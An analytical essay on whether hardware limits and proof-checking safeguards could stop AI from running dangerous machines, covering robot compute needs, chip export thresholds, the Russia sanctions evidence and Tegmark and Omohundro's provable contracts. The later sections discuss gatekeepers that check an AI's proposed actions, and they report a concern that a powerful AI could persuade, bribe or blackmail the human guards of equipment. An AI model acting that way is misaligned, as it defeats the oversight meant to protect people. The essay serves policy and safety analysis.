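Robots that can do many jobs in unfamiliar places are the best evidence for the claim that acting itself needs powerful chips. OpenVLA, a model that controls such robots, has 3.4 million times as many parameters as the RAPTOR policy, and its makers reported only about six actions a second on an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card.

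Larger models do better, but they are still unreliable at some simple jobs. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates that DeepMind reported for the July 2026 version. The robot picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind tested the November version on more than 200 real tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% above the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

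If a model like this runs in a data centre, the robot depends on the accelerators there. The computing doesn't have to stay in the data centre, though. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, offered selected partners a version that runs on the robot itself. Nvidia sells a computer for this purpose, the Jetson Thor, which is small enough to fit in a humanoid's chest. Its TPP follows from the datasheet:

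- Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second. This figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero.
- The US rule doesn't count the shortcut, and the datasheet gives 1,035 trillion without it.
- TPP = 1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The legal threshold for chips not designed or marketed for data centres is a TPP of 4,800. The Jetson Thor is about 14% below it, and the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, is above it. A general-purpose robot therefore needs computing power close to the threshold, whereas the microcontrollers in earlier examples were below it by a factor of tens of millions.

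The mismatch argument is weakest for general-purpose robots. A government could restrict the chips that run them by lowering the threshold a little, although this would also restrict more gaming cards and some car computers. But many dangerous machines don't need general skills, because they are bolted to the floor and do one thing. A humanoid might need a Jetson Thor to find a valve, walk to it and turn the handle, whereas a one-bit command is enough to open or close a motorised valve.

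### How falling costs move the boundary

Models that need an accelerator this year may not need one for long. Sastry and colleagues explain that better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations each year, and better chips provide more operations per dollar. They give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, one version of which could already run slowly on a phone.

Chess went through the same change earlier. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using hundreds of special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2009, a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength. Because it was a better program, it could play at that level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

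An H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, so a job that keeps one fully busy would fit on an unrestricted chip once the computing it needed fell by a factor of 3.3. That would take about 21 months if the computing needed halved every year, or 13 months if it fell threefold every year.

The trend can't continue down to the smallest controllers. The ATmega328P's 32 KB of program memory holds about 15 pages of plain text, and no improvement in training will fit an engineering library into it. Narrow skills may eventually run on chips like this, but broad knowledge will need at least something closer to a phone.

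Sastry and colleagues expected the trend to weaken compute governance, but they argue that much depends on whether relative or absolute ability matters. The best models will probably keep needing more computing than earlier ones, so a government can still control who builds them, but it loses control over last year's abilities. Relative ability may be what matters in competition between countries, since a rival with last year's model is a year behind.

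For physical equipment, a model's absolute ability matters more than its rank among models. A pumping station built in 2010 doesn't become harder to misuse because newer models exist. If a certain level of ability is enough to plan an attack on the station, reaching that level takes less computing every year, and it remains enough until somebody improves the station's defences. Chip limits can delay the day when many people have that ability, but the delay helps only if the owners use it to improve those defences. AI can help them do this. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the powerful chips that governments can control to prepare defences against the dangers from chips they can't control.

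### Would very low hardware limits stop machine controllers?

Some people who fear advanced AI want limits far below the current export thresholds. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. According to the post, MIRI suggests restricting hardware that manufacturers make with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, or that can do at least 15,840 trillion operations a second. The second figure is the combined speed of 16 H200s. (It has nearly the same digits as the TPP of a single H200, because the chip's speed is multiplied by 16 bits there and by 16 chips here.)

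The post argues that a low limit could backfire. An AGI that reliably avoids harming others may need more hardware than one that doesn't, because it has to do extra work to notice whom it might harm. A limit between the two amounts would allow only the dangerous kind. One commenter replies that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost never turn out ethical by luck, so a higher limit would gain nothing. The commenter seems right, but the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how much hardware either kind needs. The post cites several estimates, including its author's own, that a current high-end personal computer or something weaker could probably run an AGI. If these estimates are right, they are a reason to set the limit very low.

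The table compares the 28-nanometre limit with a much stricter one to explore how far a limit could be tightened before it affected the controllers of dangerous machines. The second would allow nothing more powerful than a Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 KB of memory and a close relative of the 6502 processor, running at about 1 MHz.

| Device | 28-nanometre limit | Commodore 64 limit |
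|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | Banned | Banned |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Banned | Banned |
| Raspberry Pi 3 (2016) | Legal | Banned |
| Crazyflie's microcontroller | Legal | Banned |
| ATmega328P | Legal | Legal if slowed to about 1 MHz |
| Relay or centrifugal governor | Legal | Legal |

The 28-nanometre limit would end the production of modern phones and laptops. It would hardly affect machine controllers, since most microcontrollers, including the Crazyflie's 90-nanometre chip, are made with older, coarser processes. A few newer microcontrollers for cars use 28 nanometres, and their makers would have to go back a generation. Some AI would also remain legal, since the Raspberry Pi 3 has a 40-nanometre chip and 1 GB of memory, which is enough to run Gemma 3 1B at a few words a second.

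The Commodore 64 limit would rule out language models on any single machine, although a regulator would also have to stop people from linking thousands of machines together. The limit would also make the RAPTOR policy impractical. The policy's network would fit in 64 KB, but the Commodore 64's processor needs about 100 cycles for each multiplication, so it would run the network about 20 times too slowly.

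Ordinary control would still be possible under such a limit. At 1 MHz, an ATmega328P could run Atmel's PID routine about 1,100 times a second, far more often than a furnace or a pump needs. Some current controllers would become illegal, including Siemens's CPU 1211C, which has 75 KB of memory. Their owners could replace them with something like the old MicroLogix 1000, which worked with 1 KB.

To make the controllers themselves illegal, a government would have to set a still lower limit on computing power, and even a ban on all computers would leave ways to start a motor. For example, the start-stop circuit on a workshop saw uses a relay to store a single bit.

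## What happened when governments restricted ordinary chips?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan restricted exports of the electronics, including ordinary chips, that Russian factories put into missiles and drones. Many of these parts cost a few dollars. The restrictions are the closest thing so far to a large test of extending chip controls beyond accelerators, though no government has tried a limit anywhere near as low as the computing power of a Commodore 64.

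### Fifty customs codes

Customs officers around the world sort goods by the same six-digit codes. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security drew up with the European Union, Japan and Britain, names 50 of these codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. It has four tiers:

- Tier 1 is integrated circuits, in four codes: processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, and everything else.
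- Tier 2 is mostly radio and navigation equipment and capacitors.
- Tier 3 includes transistors, connectors and cameras, as well as ball bearings.
- Tier 4 is machinery, such as chipmaking equipment, test instruments and computer-controlled machine tools.

Customs codes classify chips by type, so exporters don't have to work out how fast a chip is, as they do under a TPP threshold. The code for processors and controllers therefore covers even the ATmega328P. BIS notes that the 50 codes include both EAR99 goods and the accelerators in 3A090.

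The list covers a very broad range of goods but is aimed only at Russia and Belarus, so a distributor in Ohio can still sell microcontrollers to toymakers and students without checking who they are. A rule meant to keep controllers away from any dangerous person would have to cover all those customers too.

A customs code also classifies the product that crosses the border rather than the parts inside it, so a microcontroller in a washing machine crosses under the washing machine's code. Even a PLC normally has its own code, 8537.10, which is not among the 50, although other US rules restrict its sale to Russia.

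### What investigators found in recovered weapons

In August 2022, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the first detailed study of the electronics in Russian weapons used in Ukraine. *Silicon Lifeline* covered 27 weapons and other military systems. Byrne (2024), a director at RUSI, told a US Senate subcommittee that these contained at least 450 kinds of foreign component, at least 80 of which were subject to US export controls. If both minimums are close to the true numbers, exporters could generally sell about four-fifths of the kinds without a licence before the war. US-based companies had made about two-thirds of the components, according to a Reuters report in HeraldLIVE, *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022). Many cost a few dollars, and many are also used in household goods such as microwave ovens.

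Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, has recorded more than 12,000 components since the invasion. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports on a sample of 3,211. Russian companies had made about a third of the components in the sampled missiles, five times their share in the drones. Investigators identified the makers of more than 1,400 components in 20 drones of the Iranian Shahed type, and all but 15 were foreign. In a preliminary check of three weapon types, less than 10% of the components fell outside the 50 codes, so the list seems to cover the right goods.

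In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for chips. The story became well known, but Hayes writes that nobody has found direct evidence for it. The chips Russia used were ordinary enough to have come from a dishwasher, but it probably had easier ways to get them.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, keeps the largest public count of foreign components in Russia's weapons. Its *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components in 170 weapons in June 2025. By August 2026 the count had reached 5,816 components in 202 weapons, according to BlackSeaNews' *ГУР ідентифікувало вже понад 5,8 тисячі іноземних компонентів* (2026). *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that 52 of the 93 foreign components in that missile are American.

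HUR's totals partly measure how much equipment its staff have taken apart, and could have kept growing even if Russia had only been using up old stocks. The production dates on components are better evidence of what the controls did. Hayes describes a cruise missile, recovered in August 2024, that had 466 components with a known production year and origin. Russian companies had made 29% of those from 2021, but 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. At least in this missile, Russia seems to have replaced imports with its own parts. The Shahed-type drones continued to depend on imports, and one recovered in April 2023 contained a voltage converter made by a Chinese company that January.

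A few of the recovered parts are designed for AI. BlackSeaNews reports that HUR showed Ukrainian diplomats an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the predecessor of the Jetson Thor, taken from a new Russian cruise missile. The fastest Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the accelerator threshold. The rules on Russia do cover it, but Russia obtained one anyway. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 processors, memory chips, sensors and other components useful for AI in Russian uncrewed systems, most of them ordinary commercial electronics.

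### Effects on quantities and prices

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so economists rely heavily on other countries' records. The first edition of the Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up what Russia's trading partners reported selling it under the 50 "common high priority" (CHP) codes. The second edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds prices. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), written for the French research centre CEPII, compares Russia's imports product by product. *From sanctions to price surges*, by Korhonen and Simola for the Bank of Finland, studies prices. A policy paper from the business school ESCP (2026) cites research on all the goods that Western countries banned, from machinery to luxuries.

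| Study | Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Value of imports under the 50 codes | Before the invasion | Down by more than half for long periods |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Volume of imports under the 50 codes in 2023 | 2021 | Other suppliers made up the whole loss for 73% of products |
| ESCP | Volume of all banned goods | Before the war | Down by about a third |
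| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Prices under the 50 codes | Before the invasion | Up 122% |
| Korhonen and Simola | Prices of China's export-controlled goods in 2024 | 2021 | Up 87% for Russia and 9% for other buyers |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Prices Russia paid China in 2025 | Prices China's other customers paid | About 300% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Prices Russia paid all suppliers | World prices | Less than 50% higher for most of the war |

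The 87% and 9% figures come from The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), which summarised the Bank of Finland study. By these figures, Russia's prices rose about 72% relative to everyone else's.

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If most products had fully recovered by 2023 and prices had doubled, Russia should have been spending more than before, and Emlinger and Lefebvre say that it was. Part of the explanation is that Emlinger and Lefebvre count products, so a recovery in ball bearings counts as much as one in processors. The studies also use different data. Risinger and colleagues rely on sellers' reports, which they concede miss some trade. The United Arab Emirates, for example, supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023 but publishes no product-level figures. The true fall in value is probably smaller than Risinger and colleagues estimate.

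The evidence of a fall looks stronger for chips themselves. Before the war, Russia bought Tier 1 chips mainly from the Netherlands. These purchases were about $20 million a month in 2021 and reached $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile. Risinger and colleagues found that Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its sales barely made up for the loss of the Dutch ones alone. Some of the chips Hong Kong sold were probably Western ones with a mark-up. Chinese companies came to supply much of the rest of the list but did not replace Western chips.

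The price rises are also uneven. A 300% premium means Russia paid China four times the usual price, but this is an average across very different goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock found China's smallest premiums in Tiers 1 and 2, which contain the chips. Machine tools had a premium of nearly 300% and were the only group whose imports grew. Russia paid most for goods it could get from no other seller, and it still had some choice of sellers for chips. The two economists warn that such figures depend heavily on method. They don't claim that the controls caused the premiums, and Russia was already paying China extra in 2021.

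Supply routes changed more clearly than prices did. Direct sales from the coalition almost stopped, and China's share of the listed goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of 90% for sanctioned technology.

Pressure on banks could close a new supply route within weeks. India sold Russia at most about $10 million of Tier 3 electronics a month in 2023, but $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024 about handling such payments, and by September monthly sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the US threat to sanction foreign banks.

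Nobody has measured delays as carefully. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, says the bans slowed imports, but trade statistics record values and weights, not delivery times. At least one part travelled quickly, as the Chinese voltage converter reached a battlefield in Ukraine within about 15 weeks of manufacture.

### Did the controls fail?

BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* quotes RUSI researcher Jack Watling as saying in 2022 that Russia would be unable to replace the equipment it had used up if the West could deny it these components. By that standard, the controls failed. Hayes cites an estimate that one Russian factory made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* reports that HUR found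 tens of thousands of Western components in the nearly 500 drones and 50 missiles that Russia used in a single attack on Ukraine in October 2025.

Many economists think this is the wrong standard. Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that, with few exceptions, sanctions by only some countries cannot reasonably aim to stop imports, because another seller will always step in. Such sanctions can still make the buyer give up its preferred supplier and pay more. Lefebvre goes further and describes evasion as the way sanctions impose their costs. Korhonen and Simola conclude that the sanctions limited Russia's access to critical goods. In an example from their study reported by Fortune (2025), the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so Russia paid about twice as much for each bearing.

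The evidence that quality fell is weaker. In 2021, goods from the sanctioning countries cost 78% more than similar goods from elsewhere, and Emlinger and Lefebvre infer that Russia's new, cheaper suppliers sold it worse products. That may well be right, but a low price is only indirect evidence of low quality. Conflict Armament Research has at least confirmed with manufacturers that some of the recovered components were counterfeit.

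The economists have the better argument about Russia. Russia wanted far more of these goods once it was at war, so even steady imports would have meant a growing shortage. A Ukrainian official quoted by RBC-Ukraine said that Russia can't always get the components it wants, and that even when supplies arrive, the quantities and prices don't meet its needs. Such shortages matter because Russia fires hundreds of drones in a night.

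Someone who needs only a few chips would barely notice the restrictions. Even at four times the usual price, a $3 microcontroller costs $12. A hundred at the normal price cost $300, which is 0.0015% of what Russia was spending on Dutch chips each month before the war. Halving a country's imports would not stop a purchase that small.

### What carries over to accelerators

Russia had intelligence services, front companies and a friendly neighbour with a huge electronics industry, all of which a private buyer lacks. But it also needed millions of chips, and the coalition was watching specifically for its purchases. A person who wants to control one pump doesn't need a smuggling network and can buy a microcontroller from a hobby shop under their own name. The Russian case therefore probably overstates how well a similar control would work against individuals.

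A buyer of accelerators would face a problem more like Russia's, since a serious AI project needs thousands of them. Accelerators are also harder to replace than ordinary chips, because few firms make good ones. If Russia struggled to replace Dutch supplies of ordinary chips, a buyer cut off from the leading accelerators should struggle more.

Resale is a weak point in both markets. Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains, for parts from many manufacturers, to a handful of large distributors. Hayes reports that one European manufacturer could not follow its parts after sale, partly because it mass-produces them without serial numbers. An accelerator may likewise pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale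 unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Foreign resellers, however, are themselves liable under US law. The pressure on Indian banks suggests that governments can get results by concentrating on a few intermediaries.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers also took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, because investigators have exposed only a little over ten smuggling schemes and nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

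The same number of microcontrollers would be far harder to notice:

| | 450,000 accelerators | 450,000 microcontrollers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 56,000 eight-chip servers, weighing 7,300 tonnes | About 44 litres without packaging, or one cabin suitcase |
| Power in use | About 315 megawatts, not counting cooling | About 14 kilowatts, as much as five electric ovens |
| What they could do | Run one or two leading AI supercomputers | Control 450,000 separate machines |

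(The figures assume servers of 130 kg, 700 watts per accelerator as for an H200, and 30 milliwatts per microcontroller.)

If the estimate is roughly right, thousands of tonnes of servers crossed borders without being stopped, so their bulk does little to help authorities stop them in transit. Bulk matters more once the chips are running, especially if their owner gathers them in one building to train a large model.

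A government can also check where an accelerator is. CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, including video calls and in-person inspections, and preferred one that times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method, although Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, says it has serious limitations.

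The Russian controls don't show whether such checks would work, because they restricted sales without requiring the chips to report or verify anything. An ATmega328P could not support such checks, because it has no network connection and most of the machines it controls don't need one.

Controls on accelerators can also tolerate more leakage than controls on microcontrollers. If border checks had stopped 99% of the smuggled accelerators, about 4,500 would still have reached China, enough for a useful data centre but with only a hundredth of the computing power that was smuggled in. If checks stopped 99% of the same number of microcontrollers, about 4,500 would also get through, and a saboteur might need only one.

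## Could proof-checking hardware guard the equipment itself?

A government could require the equipment itself to refuse dangerous commands, no matter who sends them, as an alternative to restricting small chips. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, who runs an organisation called Beneficial AI Research, proposed an ambitious version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Secure hardware would let equipment move only after checking a mathematical proof of safety. They reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the infrastructure that AI acts on needs protection as well as the AI.

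### Proofs before actions

A formal specification is a rule precise enough for a computer to check. "Run the press carefully" is too vague to be one, but "The press never closes while something is blocking the light curtain" is close. A formal proof that a program obeys the rule is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed laws of logic. Finding the steps can be extremely hard, but checking them is mechanical. The result of the check doesn't depend on who found the proof, so people could accept one from an AI they don't trust.

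Tegmark and Omohundro use this difference to combine several kinds of safeguard:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will meet certain specifications. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for simpler guarantees, such as that a program handles its data only in permitted ways.
- A provable contract uses secure hardware to check that an action meets a specification before the action happens. It could govern drones, robots, accelerators or factories.
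- Provably compliant hardware is hardware that operates only as a provable contract allows. An accelerator of this kind would run nothing but proof-carrying code.
- A provable meta-contract sets the rules for changing other contracts, for example by a vote.

People might write a specification for a delivery drone, such as "never fly above 120 metres". An AI would then write the flight program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Secure hardware in the drone would check the proof, and if any step was wrong, the motors would get no power. If every step was right, the hardware would store the result so that it didn't have to check that program again.

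Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specifications, with help from AI, and expect AI to do most of the remaining work. They expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. An AI could use a neural network to discover a skill, but somebody would then have to turn the skill into ordinary code.

Their argument for insisting on proof relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof exists that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence. This reasoning holds for a mathematical description of a computer, but a proof may be too long for anyone to find, and a real machine can break in ways the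 description leaves out.

### What counts as "sufficiently powerful hardware"?

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. They argue that provable safeguards could stop the attack at every stage. The table also shows whether a rule that applied only to powerful computers would cover each stage.

| Stage | Proposed safeguard | Would a rule about powerful computers reach it? |
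|---|---|---|
| An AI designs the virus | It produces no design without a proof that the design is safe for people | Yes, if the AI needs accelerators |
| A data centre runs the AI | Accelerators run only certified programs | Yes |
| A factory sells accelerators | It sells none without provable safety checks | Yes |
| A machine synthesises the DNA | It doesn't operate without a proof of safety | Probably not |
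| A drone takes off | It doesn't fly without a proof of safety | Usually not |
| Bots spread propaganda | Online services demand proof that a user is human | Only if the bots need accelerators |

Companies were selling automatic DNA synthesisers in the early 1980s, so the computers of that decade could run them. Drones also need little computing, as the RAPTOR policy showed.

Tegmark and Omohundro would legally require "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to block unproven software, but they don't say how powerful the hardware must be. If a regulator borrowed the export threshold for accelerators, even the Jetson Thor, which can run a humanoid robot, would be exempt. The mandate would then cover the computers used to plan an attack but not the synthesiser or drone used to carry it out.

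Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that provable contracts must protect "every sensitive device", including DNA synthesisers and military drones, as well as critical infrastructure. This criterion depends on what a device can do rather than how fast it computes, so it could cover a pump with an 8-bit controller or no computer at all. It would also need a different law. A few chip companies could comply with a rule about powerful hardware, but a rule about sensitive devices would apply to thousands of equipment makers and everyone who already owns such a device.

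The proposal is to use proof-checking hardware first to guard nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the accelerators that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. That order seems sensible, because these sites are few and most already have guards. Pumping stations and cranes would come much later, if at all.

Omohundro has since put more weight on the devices. In *Regulating AGI*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, he concedes that people with untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they want, and that small models are harder for governments to regulate than ones that need a huge data centre. But he argues that most harm comes from what models do in the physical and social world, so he describes the provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and the software, hardware or networks it acts on. The AI proposes an action with a proof that the action meets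 the contract, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

A gate like this works the same way whether the AI runs on ten thousand accelerators or on a phone. If it treats every command alike, whether it comes from an AI or a person, it could also stop a plant operator with a grudge.

Omohundro adds that the checking hardware must itself be secure, and that this is much harder when an adversary has physical access to the device. A hobbyist can tamper with a drone at home without having to get past the fences and guards that protect a data centre.

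### Can an 8-bit chip check a proof?

Proof checkers can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that takes 300 lines of Python, and Omohundro mentions another in his essay that takes 708 lines. Both seem small enough for the ATmega328P, which has 32 KB of program memory and 2 KB of working memory.

A Metamath proof is a list of labels. The checker reads them in order and keeps a stack of formulas:

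1. If a label names an assumption, the checker puts that formula on top of the stack.
2. If a label names an axiom or an earlier theorem, the checker takes the formulas that the theorem requires off the stack, confirms that they fit, and puts the theorem's conclusion in their place.
3. When the labels run out, the stack must contain the statement to be proved and nothing else.

None of this needs a fast chip. The ATmega328P has too little memory for Python, but an engineer could rewrite the checker in C, and a few hundred lines of C usually compile to several kilobytes.

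Working memory is the main difficulty. At two bytes per symbol, ten formulas of 100 symbols each would fill 2,000 of the chip's 2,048 bytes. The checker also has to look up earlier theorems. Metamath's library had more than 23,000 of them in 2023, too many to fit in 2 KB even at one bit each. A single proof uses only some of these, and the chip could read them from a memory card as needed, but reading them this way would be slow.

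Proofs about real programs are also long. seL4, the core of an operating system, had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers first verified it, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. At that ratio, a controller program of 1,000 lines would need about 23,000 lines of proof. With 40 characters per line, the proof would take up 920 KB, or 28 times the ATmega328P's program memory. (The chip wouldn't have to store it all at once.)

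It makes more sense for a larger computer to check the proof and then sign the program, so that the small chip checks the signature instead of the proof. A digital signature is a short piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for this by including signatures in their list of things a provable contract might check.

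*NaCl on 8-Bit AVR Microcontrollers* (Hutter and Schwabe, 2013) reports how long such checks take on chips in the ATmega328P's family. Checking one signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme took 32,634,713 clock cycles, or 2.04 seconds at 16 MHz.

Two seconds is fast enough for approving a program once. The wait wouldn't matter to a waterworks that updates its pump controller twice a year, even if the chip needed another second or two to read the whole program first.

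Two seconds is far too long to spend approving each command in a fast loop. A multicopter would hit the ground before its controller had approved the first correction. On a 1 m pendulum, a two-second delay would amplify the worst measurement noise almost 600-fold, by the formula given earlier.

A cheaper check is possible if the sender and the controller share a secret key. Hutter and Schwabe report 195 cycles per byte to authenticate a message with a method called Poly1305. Each message also needs fresh key material, which the chip can make by running a cipher called Salsa20 on a 64-byte block, at 268 cycles per byte. For a 16-byte command, that gives:

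195 × 16 + 268 × 64 = 20,272 cycles, or about 1.3 milliseconds

This slightly understates the time needed, because short messages carry some fixed overhead. A hundred such checks a second would still take only about 13% of the chip's time.

| Check | Time on an ATmega328P at 16 MHz | Practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a command with an upper and a lower limit | About a millionth of a second | Every command |
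| Authenticate a 16-byte command with a shared key | About 1.3 milliseconds | Up to a few hundred commands a second |
| Check an Ed25519 signature | 2.04 seconds | Each new program |
| Check a full proof | Depends on the proof, and many won't fit | Better on a larger computer |

Newer controllers have more computing capacity. A 32-bit microcontroller like the Crazyflie's can check a signature in about a hundredth of a second, by a rough estimate.

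A shared key shows that a command came from someone who has the key, not that the command is safe. A signature shows that somebody approved the program, so it is only as reliable as the person who signed. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a powerful AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous equipment, and those who sign programs would be among them. A machine that signs automatically after checking a proof would avoid this problem, though somebody would still have to protect its key.

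Approving one small program once and letting it screen every command probably takes the least computing. For example, if a conveyor must never run faster than 50 cm a second, the chip spends two seconds at start-up confirming that the screening program is the approved one. After that, each command takes a comparison or two.

### Small programs are easier to prove

Because these controllers are small, proofs about them are easier to write. For example, the rule for the workshop saw's start-stop circuit ends with "AND NOT stop", and a useful specification is that pressing stop always turns the motor off. When someone presses stop, "NOT stop" is false. Anything joined by AND to something false is also false, so the motor goes off whether or not the start button is pressed or the motor was already running. This proves the specification without testing a saw.

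The conveyor's screening program is nearly as simple. If its last instruction replaces any speed above 50 with 50, the output never exceeds 50. The proof doesn't have to cover the code that chose the speed, which might be a PID routine or a large language model.

An 8-bit chip also makes timing easier to prove. Each instruction takes a known number of cycles, and the ATmega328P has no cache that could make an instruction's speed vary. An engineer can add up the cycles on the longest path through the program and prove that the controller always responds in time.

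Even some neural networks are small enough to verify. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The RAPTOR quadrotor policy has fewer parameters than one of those networks, although its memory makes it harder to analyse. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that proving properties of such models' internals is impractical, so his gatekeeper checks only their outputs.

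AI has made the proofs much easier to write. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a cryptographic library in C with machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification and that the result is secure. Such work was prohibitively difficult until the large language models of 2026. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker. In 2023, he and Omohundro could only predict that AI would soon be good enough to do this.

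The *libshrincs* project needed a second proof because the first shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification itself may be bad. The second proof is also mathematical for a cryptographic library, but for a pump, somebody would have to show that a program that follows the specification won't burst a pipe, which depends on how the water and steel behave.

### Where the gate has to sit

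A gate inside a controller can check only the commands that pass through it. The relay behind the controller closes for any signal of the right voltage, including one from an electrician's push button. A verified PLC program could therefore stop faulty software and bad network commands, which would have helped the water utilities a lot in July 2026. It couldn't stop someone who commands the power stage directly.

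Protection that works against every controller has to sit further along, in the power stage, the mechanism or the supply of material.

| Place | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A verified program that refuses unsafe commands | Governs only commands that pass through it |
| Power stage | A motor drive with a built-in maximum speed | Limits one quantity and can't judge the purpose |
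| Mechanism | A pressure relief valve | Suits one hazard and needs regular inspection |
| Material | A tank that holds about a day's supply of a chemical | Limits the size of an accident but doesn't prevent it |

A relief valve can be as simple as a disc that a spring holds against an opening in a pressure vessel. If the opening is 5 square centimetres and the pressure limit is 10 bar above the surrounding air, the spring must push with 1,000,000 pascals × 0.0005 square metres = 500 newtons, about the weight of a 51 kg person. Above 10 bar, the pressure lifts the disc and the vessel vents, regardless of any computer's commands.

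Waterworks use the last method for treatment chemicals. Under design standards shared by a group of states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi, a day tank, which feeds the dosing pump, should hold no more than 30 hours' supply. If a fault made the pump run ten times too fast, the tank would be empty within three hours. Customers could still get a harmful dose in that time, but the pump could not draw from the main store.

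Many dangerous commands are ordinary ones given at the wrong moment, such as opening a breaker or lowering a crane's load. A fixed limit can't prevent these, so the gate has to depend on sensors that track what is happening around the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro note that an adversary might tamper with a single camera. They propose checking several sensors against each other, and they list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

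Refusing a command can also be dangerous. If the gate stops a cooling pump because a proof is missing, the machine overheats. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware could erase its keys or disable itself when someone tampers with it, but they acknowledge that attackers might use this to put the equipment out of service. At a water utility, that could stop the pumps, which is the kind of harm the hardware is supposed to prevent.

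### A speed limit in the power stage

One kind of power stage, the frequency converter, already has a built-in limit because of export law. It takes mains electricity at 50 or 60 Hz and supplies it to a motor at whatever frequency the user chooses, which sets the motor's speed. The speed of a basic two-pole motor in revolutions per minute is just under 60 times the frequency, or nearly 3,000 at 50 Hz.

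Governments restrict fast converters because uranium centrifuges need them. The US control list covers them in category 3A225, which follows the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules. A converter falls in the category if it has all of these characteristics:

- its multiphase output provides at least 40 volt-amperes;
- it operates at 600 Hz or more;
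- it controls the frequency to better than 0.2%.

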